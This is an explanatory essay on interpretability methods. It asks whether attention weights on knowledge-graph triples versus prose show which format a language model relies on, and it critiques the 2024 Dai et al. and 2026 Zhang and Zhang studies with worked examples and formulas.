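# Attention Shares as Evidence of Which Knowledge Format a Language Model Relies On

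## How attention to parts of a prompt is measured

A large language model can answer questions from material placed in its prompt, the text it receives before it starts to write. That material may be prose, a table, or facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. The same fact can be written in any of these formats, so anyone who builds a question-answering system has to pick one and would like to know which one the model relies on. A common way to find out is to add up the model's attention weights on each part of the prompt. These weights determine how much information from earlier words the model mixes into later ones.

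Suppose a user asks a model "Who was the architect of Gehry Tower?" and the prompt contains the answer twice. It appears first as the triple (Gehry Tower, architect, Frank Gehry), an example from *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought* (2024), by Dai, Hua and colleagues. It appears later in the sentence "Frank Gehry was the architect of Gehry Tower, an office building in Hanover." (Without the phrase about the office building, this would be a verbalised triple, which is an ordinary sentence with exactly the triple's content.) The model replies "Frank Gehry". The reply doesn't show which line the model used, because either would have led to the same words, and the model may have needed neither if its training data covered the tower.

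### The attention formula

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introductory guide, explains that each layer updates a token's vector with context from other tokens. The model predicts the next token from the final layer's vectors.

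Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, set out the calculation that most language models still use in some form. An attention head is one of several such calculations that run in parallel within a layer. It multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices, which gives each position a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, the head compares the query at $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, turns the scores into weights, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

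$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(s_{im})},\qquad o_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j$$

The score $s_{ij}$ is high when the query and key point in similar directions. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores from growing with $d_k$. If the entries were independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the raw dot product would have variance $d_k$. The middle formula is the softmax function, which turns finite scores into positive weights and makes the weights from each position sum to one. Positions after $i$ get a score of minus infinity and therefore a weight of zero, so position $i$ can't use information from them. The attention weight $a_{ij}$ is therefore the fraction of one head's total weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$.

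Because the weights sum to one, each depends on everything else in the prompt. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a fourth token with a score of 1 lowers the first token's weight to 0.53, even though that token's key matches the query as well as before.

The original Transformer had eight heads in each layer, and the small version of GPT-2 has twelve. Mistral-7B, a widely used open model, has 32 heads in each of 32 layers, so each position has 1,024 separate sets of attention weights. Each layer joins the outputs of its heads end to end, multiplies them by another matrix and adds the result to the position's vector.

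Attention weights belong to positions, and after the first layer a position holds information from more than its own token. By the middle of the model's layers, the vector at the full stop after "Hanover" may contain much of the sentence, and perhaps something of the triple earlier in the prompt. In *AttnTrace*, a study of tracing an answer back to malicious text in a prompt, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) look at the final tokens of documents because those tokens generally gather information from the whole document.

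### One number per segment

For a 500-token prompt, each head has a 500 × 500 table of weights. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the tables from all heads and layers as one four-dimensional array (layers × heads × tokens × tokens). For a prompt of this length, the array in Mistral-7B has 256 million entries, nearly half of them zero because tokens cannot attend to later tokens.

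To reduce the array, a researcher marks off prompt segments, such as the instructions, the worked examples, the triples, the prose and the question. The attention share of a segment $S$ is the sum of the weights on all its tokens. Attention per token is that share divided by the number of tokens in the segment, $|S|$:

$$A_S^{(l,h)}(i)=\sum_{j\in S}a_{ij}^{(l,h)},\qquad \text{attention per token}=\frac{A_S^{(l,h)}(i)}{|S|}$$

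Here $l$ is the layer, $h$ is the head, and $i$ is the position the attention comes from. The researcher picks a value for each of these or averages over it, which gives one number per segment.

If the segments cover every token without overlapping, their shares add up to one, even after averaging. Published shares do not always do so. *The Structural Attention Tax* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) treats instructions, worked examples, triples and question as the four parts of a complete attention budget. But in its last-layer figures for LLaMA-3-8B on a set of commonsense questions, the shares in a prompt without triples add up to 42 percent. The other 58 percent presumably fell on tokens outside the marked regions. The first token is a likely candidate because it is often an attention sink (a token that receives much attention whatever its content).

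### Choices that change the number

Attention weights can be read from different token positions. If a prompt ends in "Answer:" and the reply begins with "Frank", the model produces "Frank" from the vector at the final colon. Dai and colleagues read the weights at that colon. Zhang and Zhang report attention for "the first answer token", which could mean either the weights at the colon, which help produce "Frank", or the weights at "Frank", which help produce what follows. This one-token difference may matter little for a long answer, but it could matter more for factual answers, many of which are only two or three tokens long.

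Other studies average over the whole reply. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, sum the weights on a segment and average over all the answer's tokens, separately for each head. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) also averages over all generated tokens, and counts the text generated so far as a third region alongside the image and the written prompt. The three proportions sum to one, so weight on the growing reply reduces the share left for the image and written prompt. Comparing a short answer with a long one by this method therefore mixes the effect of format with the effect of length.

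Attention can also be measured before the model begins its answer. *AttnComp* (Luo, Cao and Luo, 2025) takes the attention weights from each question token to the context, sums them over each segment of context, and averages the sums over the question's tokens. The context must come before the question in the prompt, because causal masking prevents tokens from attending to later ones, so these weights would otherwise all be zero.

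Dai and colleagues measure attention only in the last layer, as do Zhang and Zhang in their main analysis. That layer is nearest the output, but its attention shares can differ greatly from those in other layers. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) trained 20 artificial prompt tokens to improve how Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, labels abusive comments. The share of attention on those tokens peaked at 0.252 in layer 7 and fell to 0.021 by the final layer.

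Even which of two segments gets more attention can change from layer to layer, so measuring a single layer can be misleading. In Zhang and Zhang's supplementary figures for LLaMA-3-8B, on prompts that contain relevant triples and worked examples, the examples get 20.9 percent of the attention in layer 10 and the triples get 8.1 percent. In layer 20 the triples get more, 7.5 percent to 5.8 percent. In the last layer the examples are slightly ahead again, 6.3 percent to 6.0 percent.

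Heads within a model differ too. Luo and colleagues used questions with labeled evidence sentences and found that certain heads in the middle layers consistently gave more weight to the evidence. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Phi-3.5-mini is given a passage about an American football game and asked how long a certain kicker's shortest field goal was. One head in layer 19 put high weights on the three distances that the answer mentions, while two other heads, in layers 6 and 25, put theirs on parts of the passage that seem unrelated to the answer. Averaging such heads can hide the informative one. If one head out of 32 gives the triple a weight of 0.90 and the others give it 0.01 each, the average is 0.04.

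The alternative is to select heads. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* scores each head by the total attention weight it gives from the final colon to the labels of eight worked examples, and keeps the top 3 percent over 50 queries. This is a sensible way to find heads that attend strongly to labels, but because they were chosen for that attention, it can't also count as evidence that the model attends to labels.

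Dai and colleagues combine attention heads by adding up their weights and rescaling the result to sum to one. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) averages over output positions first, then does the same to compute the attention each token receives. As long as no position is left out, adding and rescaling gives the same result as a plain average over heads, because each head's weights sum to one.

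The equivalence no longer holds when a token is dropped. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025), a study of models that process images, sets the weight on the first token to zero and rescales the remaining weights to sum to one before averaging over layers. The motive is reasonable, given how much weight that token tends to absorb, but the rescaling affects layers unevenly. A segment with a share of 0.05 rises to 0.50 in a layer where the first token takes 0.90, but to only 0.056 in a layer where it takes 0.10. As a result, the layers that gave the prompt's content the least weight count as much as any other in the average.

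Studies differ in which tokens they count. Zhang and Zhang count every token of a region. Dai and colleagues count only the tokens that spell the answer and divide by the number of times the answer occurs. In the Gehry prompt, they would compare "Frank Gehry" in the triple with "Frank Gehry" in the sentence. Counting only answer words keeps articles and prepositions from inflating the figure for prose, but it also leaves out the word "architect", and neither line answers the question without it. Wang and colleagues average over the $K$ tokens of a text that have the highest weights, because they argue that only a few tokens carry a useful signal. When $K$ is at least the length of the text, their score is attention per token.

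**Share or attention per token.** Attention share and attention per token can rank the same parts of a prompt differently. Suppose the triple in the Gehry prompt has 8 tokens and an attention share of 0.12, and the sentence has 20 tokens and a share of 0.20. The sentence has the larger share, but the triple gets more attention per token (0.12/8 = 0.015, against 0.20/20 = 0.010). Zhang and Zhang's results for Mistral-7B show a similar reversal. On commonsense questions, the worked examples have a larger share than the relevant triples (13.3 percent against 10.3), but the paper's per-token estimates for the model are 0.34 percent for triples and 0.13 percent for the examples.

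Attention per token corrects for length, but it favors terse text. Deleting eight filler tokens that together hold only 0.01 of the weight, with all other scores unchanged, leaves the sentence with 12 tokens at about 0.016 each. The triple still has about 0.015 per token, so the ranking flips back, even though the deleted tokens had hardly any attention. Per-token figures suit questions about how strongly a kind of text draws attention. The share of the whole segment is a more natural measure of whether the model relied on the triple or the sentence, because testing that would mean removing the whole segment.

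*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) measures attention from the last input position in every layer and reports a relative share, which is the attention on one segment divided by the total attention on two segments. It also reports a version that accounts for the size of the value vectors. In the Gehry prompt, the triple's relative share would be 0.12/0.32, or 0.375. This measure helps when one version of a prompt contains extra text, which draws attention away from both segments. However, a segment's relative share can rise even as it loses attention. If both segments' shares fell to 0.08, the triple's relative share would rise to 0.5.

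### Getting the weights out of the model

All of these measurements need access to a model's internals, but the companies that sell closed models typically return only text and perhaps some probabilities. Dai and colleagues tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on their questions but could measure attention only in two sizes of Vicuna, an open model. For answers written by a closed model, Wang and colleagues suggest giving the prompt and the answer to an open model such as Llama-3.1-8B and reading its attention weights. This may be good enough for tracking down a malicious instruction, but it isn't evidence of which format the closed model relies on, because the weights come from a different model.

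Even with open models, the full table of attention weights may not be available to measure. The table grows with the square of the prompt's length, and moving it in and out of a graphics processor's main memory takes time. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by never writing the table to main memory. It works through the keys and values in blocks small enough for the processor's fast on-chip memory, keeps a running maximum and a running sum for the softmax, and rescales the partial results as each new block arrives. The output is exact, and on GPT-2 the attention step ran up to 7.6 times faster.

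*OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) reports that programs of this type are now the default in vLLM and SGLang, two common systems for running language models. A researcher who wants the weights must use a slower implementation or modify the fast one. Blum and colleagues modified the fast one to export only the weights that exceed a threshold, which is fine for spotting peaks but risky for computing shares. If the weights in the Gehry example were spread evenly within each format and the threshold were 0.012, the weights for every token of the triple would be exported and none for the sentence, even though the sentence has the larger share.

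### What reliance means

Reliance, in contrast to attention, is about what the model would have done with a different prompt. A model relies on a segment to the degree that its output would change if somebody removed the segment or altered its content. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define the influence of a set of tokens in nearly the same way, by removal, and measure it as a fall in the log-probability of the answer. For an answer $Y$, a prompt $X$ and a segment $S$:

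$$\Delta_S=\log p(Y\mid X)-\log p(Y\mid X\ \text{without}\ S)$$

Suppose the model gives "Frank Gehry" a probability of 0.90 with both lines present, 0.88 without the triple and 0.60 without the sentence. The natural log of the probability drops by 0.02 without the triple and by 0.41 without the sentence, so the model relied more on the sentence, regardless of which line had more attention per token. Altering works similarly, except that the experimenter changes the name in the triple to "Renzo Piano", leaves the sentence unchanged, and checks which name the model outputs. Deleting and altering can give different results, since deleting one of two copies of a fact may change nothing while the other copy remains.

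An ablation removes or masks part of the input or the model and measures how the output changes. Aleksandrov and colleagues found that their artificial prompt tokens received only 0.021 of the attention in the final layer, but when they blocked the model's access to such tokens, its accuracy fell to what it had been without prompt training. Someone who looked only at attention in the final layer might well have concluded that the tokens didn't matter. Aleksandrov and colleagues call their attention profiles "descriptive" and base their claim that the model uses the tokens on masking.

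An attention share can serve as an attribution score, a number that expresses how much some part of the input influenced the output. Its quality depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what actually determined the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property, which they think may be a standard that no method can meet, and ask for a graded notion. A graded notion suits attention shares well, because they could rank segments correctly for most questions but not all, or in one model but not another.

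Measuring attention instead of running ablations mainly saves compute. Ablation requires another pass through the model for every segment and every question, whereas the model already computes its attention weights when it answers.

### From more attention to more reliance

Studies of prompt formats often take the step from attention to reliance in a sentence or two. Dai and colleagues reason that a higher proportion of attention on the answer's tokens makes the model more likely to include that answer in its reply. They then offer the greater attention to answers in triples as the explanation of why models do better with triples than with prose. Zhang and Zhang are more guarded and call their attention results correlational. Spelled out for two segments that state the same fact in different formats, the inference needs something like the following premises:

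1. The positions, layers and heads in the measurement are those through which the fact reaches the output.
2. Weight on a segment's positions is weight on what that segment states, and not on punctuation or on content that those positions took in from elsewhere in the prompt.
3. The segment with more weight contributes more to the vectors that the heads produce.
4. The rest of the model carries this larger contribution through to the answer.
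5. The difference in weight comes from the format, and not from length, order or wording.
6. Therefore, removing or altering the segment with more attention would change the answer more, and the model relies more on that segment's format.

Premise 1 is doubtful for any study that measures attention in a single layer, given how much the layers of LLaMA-3-8B differ. Premise 2 is weakest in the late layers, where positions hold a good deal of information about more than their own tokens. Premise 3 would follow from the formula if all value vectors had the same size and direction, but a head sums $a_{ij}v_j$, so a small weight on a long vector can contribute more than a large weight on a short one. Premise 4 concerns everything that happens after the weighted sum, and the weights contain no information about that. Experimenters can do the most about premise 5, by matching the two segments in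 length and swapping their order.

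## Triples against prose: the 2024 knowledge graph study

Dai and colleagues looked for the best way to put knowledge graph facts into a prompt. They expected prose to work best, because language models learn mostly from prose. They found that triples worked better, and attributed this to the answer's words receiving more attention in triples. They published the final version in *Knowledge-Based Systems* in 2025, but the study used older models, ChatGPT and two sizes of Vicuna (7 and 13 billion parameters), which dates from 2023.

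### Five ways to supply the facts

The questions come from three datasets that draw on Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph. Each question has a matching database query, which let the experimenters retrieve the chain of triples that leads to the answer. They call this chain the core reasoning path. They kept 64 questions from the dataset QALD-7 and sampled 2,000 each from LC-QuAD 2.0 and KQAPro. For each question, the model got one of five kinds of input:

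1. no facts at all
2. the triples, in no particular order
3. "meta paths", which join triples that share an entity into a chain
4. sentences that a set of rules produced from the meta paths
5. fluent text that MVP, a text-generation model, wrote from the meta paths

The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt contained only the reasoning path. The figures come from the preprint, which had the longer title *Counter-intuitive: Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought*.

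| Model and dataset | No facts | Triples | Meta paths | The two prose versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, QALD-7 | 71.45 | 84.01 | 84.01 | 75.07 and 73.62 |
| ChatGPT, LC-QuAD 2.0 | 16.42 | 50.80 | 50.29 | 23.28 and 21.12 |
| ChatGPT, KQAPro | 15.77 | 49.33 | 48.10 | 34.93 and 27.15 |
| Vicuna 7B, KQAPro | 3.55 | 23.10 | 22.09 | 12.19 and 10.88 |

Joining triples into chains made almost no difference, but scores dropped sharply when the chains were turned into sentences. On LC-QuAD 2.0, the drop erased most of what ChatGPT had gained from being given the facts. This is odd if the sentences stated those facts, since ChatGPT could surely read a sentence that named the architect of a building.

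In another experiment, Dai and colleagues deleted the whole reasoning path and left only neighboring triples in the prompt. ChatGPT still scored 27.51 on LC-QuAD 2.0, higher than its best score with prose on that dataset (26.98), even though the prose was supposed to cover the path. Both sizes of Vicuna showed the same pattern.

The most likely reason is that the prose left out facts from the triples. Tian, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Exploration of Knowledge Graph Alignment with Large Language Models*, used the same text generator and found that it often omitted information and sometimes made it up. Missing facts can't fully explain the result, because the rule-written sentences also did badly on LC-QuAD 2.0, and rules don't have to drop anything. But without a check of the sentences against the triples, the table compares triples with prose that may not contain the same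 facts.

Extra facts widened the gap between triples and prose. When the experimenters added two steps of neighboring triples around each point on the path, ChatGPT's score on KQAPro rose from 49.33 to 54.03 with triples but fell to 22.60 and 17.20 with the two prose versions. Either longer prose was harder for ChatGPT to search, or the conversion to prose got worse with more triples.

### Human-written documents

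Dai and colleagues ran a second experiment without generated prose, because a text generator could lose facts. They used DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia documents in which human annotators have marked the facts as triples. They chose 800 documents and gave the model either the document or its triples in random order.

The study used one-hop, two-hop and three-hop questions, which needed one, two and three triples respectively. On one-hop questions, ChatGPT got 55.25 percent right with the documents and 73.38 percent with the triples. The preprint gives 25.25 percent for the documents, which would make the gap 48 points instead of 18. In the preprint, Vicuna 13B got 27.62 percent with documents and 60.13 percent with triples.

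Triples help mostly with looking up a single fact, and the gap nearly closes on harder questions. ChatGPT scored 14.25 with documents and 19.88 with triples on two-hop questions, and 14.00 and 18.25 on three-hop questions. Vicuna 13B scored 15.37 and 16.38 on two-hop questions, a difference of eight questions out of 800.

This is roughly what one would expect given how the questions were made. The experimenters inserted triples into question templates and had ChatGPT reword the result. The triple (Gaozong, date of death, 1187) became "What is the date of death of Gaozong?" and then "When did Gaozong die?" Someone with the triples only has to find the one used to make the question, while someone with the document has to work out which sentence expresses that relation, perhaps with a pronoun in place of the name, and ignore everything that no annotator marked. The triples are in effect an extract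 of the document, limited to the kind of fact needed to answer the questions.

Some of the longer questions were also poor. One asks which administrative entities lie within the entity that includes Lin'an. That entity is China, which contains many administrative entities, but the reference answer is only Bianjing. With either format, a model could answer correctly and get no credit.

The scoring may have favored triples as well. The study counted an answer as correct if its string similarity to the reference, measured by a standard Python function, was at least 0.7. "The architect of Gehry Tower was Frank Gehry" has a similarity of 0.4 to "Frank Gehry", so it counts as wrong. Dai and colleagues asked for bare names and put examples in the prompt, but the models still sometimes replied in sentences. If they did so more often when given prose than when given triples, answer style explains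 some of the gap. Counting full-sentence replies under each format would show how much.

For models of that generation, the accuracy results support pasting in triples rather than running them through a weak text generator when the facts are already in a knowledge graph. They also support using a list of extracted facts instead of the original document for simple lookups. Supporting a claim about the format itself would require comparing the triples with prose that contains the same facts in about the same number of words, using questions that weren't derived from the triples.

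### The attention measure

To explain the gap, Dai and colleagues measured the attention in Vicuna's last layer from the final colon to the answer's words, per occurrence of the answer, and averaged the results over the dataset.

In symbols, let $c$ be the position of the colon, $L$ the last layer and $H$ the number of heads. For a format $F$, let $T_F$ be the positions of all tokens that spell the answer and $n_F$ the number of times the answer occurs. The score is then

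$$P_F=\frac{1}{n_F}\sum_{j\in T_F}\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}a^{(L,h)}_{cj}$$

They did this with two kinds of prompt. One kind contained only triples or only prose, as in the accuracy experiments. The other contained both. These are the results for Vicuna 7B on KQAPro, presumably in percent:

| Prompt | Answer words in prose | Answer words in triples | Advantage of triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One format alone | 2.46 | 3.80 | 54 percent |
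| Both formats together | 1.12 | 1.31 | 17 percent |

The answer's words got more attention weight in triples than in prose, both when the formats were in separate prompts and when they shared one. The advantage was less than a third as large in the shared prompt.

### From the attention scores to the accuracy gap

When each format has a prompt to itself, the two attention weights are divided by different softmax sums. If the sum over the whole prompt were 54 percent larger with prose, the weight on "Frank Gehry" would fall from 3.80 to 2.46 even if the name's score before softmax were the same. The articles, prepositions and verbs in the prose could add that much. Whether they did depends on how long the prose was, and prose that had lost facts might have been shorter than the triples.

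The attention gap could also result from the accuracy gap. By the last layer, earlier layers may already have put the answer into the vector at the colon, so its query would match the answer's words wherever they appear. Suppose that, in both formats, the answer's words get 12 percent of the attention when Vicuna 7B is about to answer correctly and 1.3 percent when it isn't. Vicuna 7B was right on 23.10 percent of the questions with triples and 10.88 percent with fluent prose, if the last column of the preprint's table is the fluent version. The averages would then be 3.8 percent for triples and 2.5 percent for prose, almost exactly the reported scores, even if format had no direct effect on attention. The 12 and the 1.3 are invented, but the data that Dai and colleagues report don't rule them out. Testing them would require separate averages for correct and incorrect answers.

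Neither objection applies to the prompts that contain both formats, because there the two scores share one softmax sum and come from the same replies. The 17 percent difference is therefore better evidence that the two formats differ in how strongly they draw attention. But it is small compared with the rough doubling in accuracy, and it has its own problems.

When a prompt contains both formats, one is closer to the question. If the triples were always closer, position may account for part of the 17 percent. Putting each format first in half of the prompts would control for this.

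Triples repeat a name in every fact about it, while prose tends to switch to "he" or "it". One of the paper's sample prompts has four triples that name Frank Gehry as the architect of the DZ Bank building, the IAC Building, the Toledo Museum of Art and Gehry Tower. Only the Gehry Tower triple supports the answer to a question about that building, but the score averages the weight on all four mentions. Averaging can also hide how much attention triples get in total. Four mentions with 1.31 percent each add up to 5.24 percent, while a single mention in prose might have 1.12 percent. Totals would better show how much attention the answer gets from each format.

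The experiment with deleted reasoning paths showed that words mentioned in irrelevant facts can affect the answer. Asked which occupation belongs to manga, ChatGPT answered illustration, storytelling and comic art when given no facts. When given neighboring triples such as (Akira Toriyama, occupation, mangaka), it gave the expected answer, "mangaka", even though the fact that would have led to it had been deleted.

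**Missing answers.** Some KQAPro questions ask for a count or for true or false, and an answer such as "three" need not appear in the facts. The accuracy figures cover all questions, but the attention scores can only cover those whose answer appears in the prompt. The prose may also lack the answer's words if the text generator dropped the decisive fact. If those cases are scored as zero, the attention gap partly measures lost facts.

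The choice of layer is harder to defend. Dai and colleagues took their measure from *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which studied how GPT2-XL and GPT-J label a text after seeing a few labeled examples. That paper also sums the attention weights across heads and reads them from the last position of the prompt, but it does so in every layer and then tests whether the model outputs the label whose word got more attention. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score came close to 0.8 in the deep layers, while the early layers added very little.

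Wang and colleagues also cut the attention from the label words back to the example texts before them. Doing this in the first five layers changed the models' outputs considerably, but doing it in the last five had little effect, because the label words had already absorbed the relevant information from the examples. By the last layer, "Frank Gehry" in a triple may well have absorbed information from the earlier tokens "Gehry Tower" and "architect" in the same way.

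Dai and colleagues report neither a prediction test nor an intervention of this kind. The borrowed measure is also weaker in its new setting because the answers being compared appear in different contexts. In the 2023 study, the label words all stand in the same place in the same template. The study notes that a weight may differ from the model's probability for that label by a constant factor, for instance because of the size of the vectors involved, and its test tolerates this. But an answer in a triple has a comma before it and a bracket after it, while the same answer in prose might follow a verb. If the factor differs between triples and prose, a 17 percent difference in weight could correspond to no difference in contribution, or to a much larger one.

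### The missing ablation

When Dai and colleagues deleted 90 percent of the nodes from the largest sets of triples, ChatGPT's accuracy on KQAPro fell from 54.03 to 19.91, and Vicuna 7B's from 27.63 to 10.49. This is good evidence that both models relied on triples when the prompt contained no other knowledge. It doesn't help compare triples with prose, because those prompts contained no prose and the researchers did not run the same deletions on prose.

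To test the attention claim, the study needed prompts containing both formats and a way to remove one. This would have taken little extra work. Accuracy for each format alone had already been measured, so measuring accuracy with both together would have been enough for a first estimate. If Vicuna 7B had scored 23 percent with both, removing the prose would have left its accuracy unchanged, and removing the triples would have lowered it by about 12 points. If it had scored 30 percent, the prose must have contributed something, despite receiving less attention.

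Beyond the accuracy results, the attention scores show only that in Vicuna's last layer, an answer gets somewhat more weight per mention in triples than in prose. This fits the explanation Dai and colleagues favor, that triples are easier to use because they contain fewer irrelevant words, but it fits several others equally well. There are no attention scores for ChatGPT, which had the most striking accuracy figures.

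### Later results

Tian and colleagues came closest to a replication. They compared 13 formats on 15 models, ranging from 125 million parameters to GPT-4o, and lists of plain triples did best on average. Generated prose did worse than in earlier work by Wu and colleagues, and Tian and colleagues concluded that prose generators need training on the data at hand. Triples therefore still ranked above prose on newer models, but poorly written prose may explain much of the gap. Changing only the punctuation around the parts of a triple also changed scores by up to 10.7 points on average.

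"Triples" can therefore refer to several input formats. *KG-LLM-Bench* (2025) wrote knowledge graphs in several structured notations and found an average score of 0.42 for JSON, a common data format, 0.35 for RDF Turtle and 0.34 for JSON-LD. The last two identify things by long web addresses, which makes the prompt longer and probably harder to parse. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) compared seven such notations on real questions, but acknowledges that it can't separate the effects of names and syntax because both changed together. An attention study that compares "triples" with prose has the same ambiguity.

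Format seems to affect larger models less. Tian and colleagues found that code-like descriptions of a graph failed on small models but did about as well as plain triples on ChatGPT and GPT-4o. *Lost in Serialization* (2025) tested models on graph problems in several notations. The small Qwen-7B did best with JSON, solving 34 percent, while gpt-oss-120B solved 88 percent in every notation but one. Neither result is about prose, and the graph problems are artificial. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a gap measured on Vicuna in 2024 is the same size in a current model, or that it exists there at all.

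Fair prose has also become easier to produce. *OMNIA* (2026) had a language model turn 500 candidate triples into sentences. The model changed the meaning of 8 percent of them when given a simple instruction, but got all 500 right when told to convert each triple as it stood, whether or not it was true. Triples verbalised this accurately would solve the problem of lost facts. The rest of the comparison could use the design of *CoTKR* (2024), a fixed question-answering prompt with one slot for the knowledge, which can hold triples, sentences or a summary. The summary wouldn't be a fair match for the triples, because the model sees the question when writing it and can leave out whatever seems irrelevant. Zhang and Zhang's 2026 experiments add another control, triples unrelated to the question.

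*Format as a Prior* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence against inferring reliance from attention. It tested ten models on prompts in which prose and triples of matched content disagreed, and found that the models followed the prose about twice as often as the triples. In the three models whose attention it measured, 82 percent of the answers that followed only one source followed the one that received less attention.

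## Relevant triples, irrelevant triples and plain text: a 2026 controlled comparison

Dai and colleagues couldn't separate format from content, because their prose may have lacked some of the facts in the triples. In June 2026 Zhang and Zhang tried to separate them by adding triples unrelated to the question. If useless triples draw as much attention as useful ones, the format is probably the reason. They concluded that triples get two to three times as much attention per token as prose with the same meaning, whether or not they help, and that the worked examples in the prompt therefore get less. They call this the "structural attention tax", but their tables support only part of the conclusion.

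### The conditions

The study used Mistral-7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, both stored at 4 bits per weight to save memory, and about 200 questions from each of three datasets. CommonsenseQA offers five answer options per question, HotpotQA asks questions that require combining several facts, and TriviaQA asks trivia questions. Every prompt had an instruction, three worked examples and the question. Between the examples and the question, the experimenters put one of the following:

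- nothing
- relevant triples, meaning the three triples from ConceptNet (a knowledge graph of everyday facts) that an automatic measure rated most similar to the question
- irrelevant triples, also from ConceptNet's format but unrelated to the question
- neutral text, meaning ordinary sentences of about the same length as the triples
- verbalised triples, meaning the relevant triples rewritten as sentences

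For HotpotQA, the researchers also tried a Wikipedia passage retrieved by BM25, a standard keyword search. In two more conditions, they added triples only when the model seemed unsure of its answer, which made little difference.

The verbalised triples are the most direct test of the claim about format, since they keep the content and change only how it is written. The irrelevant triples keep the format but change the content. Neutral text differs from the relevant triples in both format and content, so comparing those two conditions alone can't separate the effects of each.

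On CommonsenseQA, the "relevant" triples were only weakly related to the questions. Their average similarity to the question was 0.105, on a scale where identical texts score 1, while the irrelevant triples averaged 0.004. Comparing weakly related triples with unrelated ones makes it more likely that a study will find that relevance doesn't matter.

### Where the attention went

The table gives attention shares in Mistral's last layer on CommonsenseQA, in percent. The bottom row is whatever the marked segments leave over.

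| Segment | No triples | Relevant triples | Irrelevant triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Worked examples | 22.8 | 13.3 | 14.0 |
| Triples | none | 10.3 | 7.7 |
| Question | 36.4 | 40.1 | 41.8 |
| Everything else | 34.6 | 30.9 | 31.2 |

Zhang and Zhang report a share of about 3 percent for neutral text. They give this number in the body of the paper but not in any table, so readers can't tell which questions it covers or how much it varied.

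The drop from 22.8 to 13.3 percent is the source of the paper's headline figure, a loss of "up to 42%" in attention to the examples. This drop is close to the largest in the tables. On TriviaQA, Mistral's attention to the examples falls from 13.5 to 12.0 percent, a relative loss of 11 percent.

All of these shares come from questions that the model answered correctly without triples but incorrectly with relevant ones. Mistral had only 18 such questions among the 200 from CommonsenseQA, and LLaMA had two on HotpotQA. Unless the attention analysis used a larger set, some of its averages are based on very few questions.

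### How an added segment dilutes attention

Some loss of attention follows from softmax alone. Take one head and one position $i$. Let $Z_0$ be the sum of $e^{s_{ij}}$ over the tokens already in the prompt, and $Z_K$ the same sum over the tokens of an added segment $K$. If the existing scores stay the same, the share of any other segment $R$ changes as follows:

$$A_R^{(0)}=\frac{\sum_{j\in R}e^{s_{ij}}}{Z_0},\qquad A_R^{(K)}=\frac{\sum_{j\in R}e^{s_{ij}}}{Z_0+Z_K}=A_R^{(0)}\cdot\frac{Z_0}{Z_0+Z_K}=A_R^{(0)}\,(1-A_K)$$

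The last step works because the added segment's share is $A_K=Z_K/(Z_0+Z_K)$. Every other segment's share shrinks by the same percentage, which equals the added segment's share. If the new text gets 10 percent of the attention, every other segment loses a tenth of the share it had. This is true whether the new text is triples, prose or unrelated text.

Park, Jo and colleagues (2026) derive a similar result in *SharpDraft* for small models that draft text for larger ones to check. For a fixed group of high-scoring tokens, doubling the number of other tokens halves the group's odds (its share divided by the other tokens' share), provided the average gap in scores stays the same. They warn that content and positions also change as a text grows, so the formula doesn't prove that the number of tokens caused an observed drop. That warning applies here too.

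The number of tokens may hardly matter if their scores are low. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in up to 32,000 tokens of other text and asked five small models for the code. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was right at least 96 percent of the time when the surrounding text was neutral. Its accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 percent when the same length of text was made up of similar statements about codes, some of which gave the river a different code.

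For Mistral on CommonsenseQA, relevant triples received 10.3 percent of the attention. If the other shares had shrunk proportionally, each would have fallen to 0.897 of its earlier value. Two came very close to this, with the instruction falling from 6.2 to 5.4 percent (5.6 expected) and "everything else" from 34.6 to 30.9 (31.0 expected). But the examples fell from 22.8 to 13.3 (20.5 expected), and the question rose from 36.4 to 40.1 (32.7 expected).

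So dilution accounts for about 2.3 of the 9.5 percentage points that the examples lost. The other 7.2 points almost exactly match what the question gained over its predicted share. "Tax" is a poor name for this loss, because in the last layer most of the attention that left the examples seems to have gone to the question and not to the triples.

The formula holds for each head separately, but the published shares are presumably averages over heads. If the heads that attend most to the examples also attend most to the triples, dilution could reduce the examples' share by more than the averages suggest, and could even account for the entire drop. But dilution can't explain why the question's share rose. With fixed scores, that share would fall in every head and therefore on average, so the scores must have changed.

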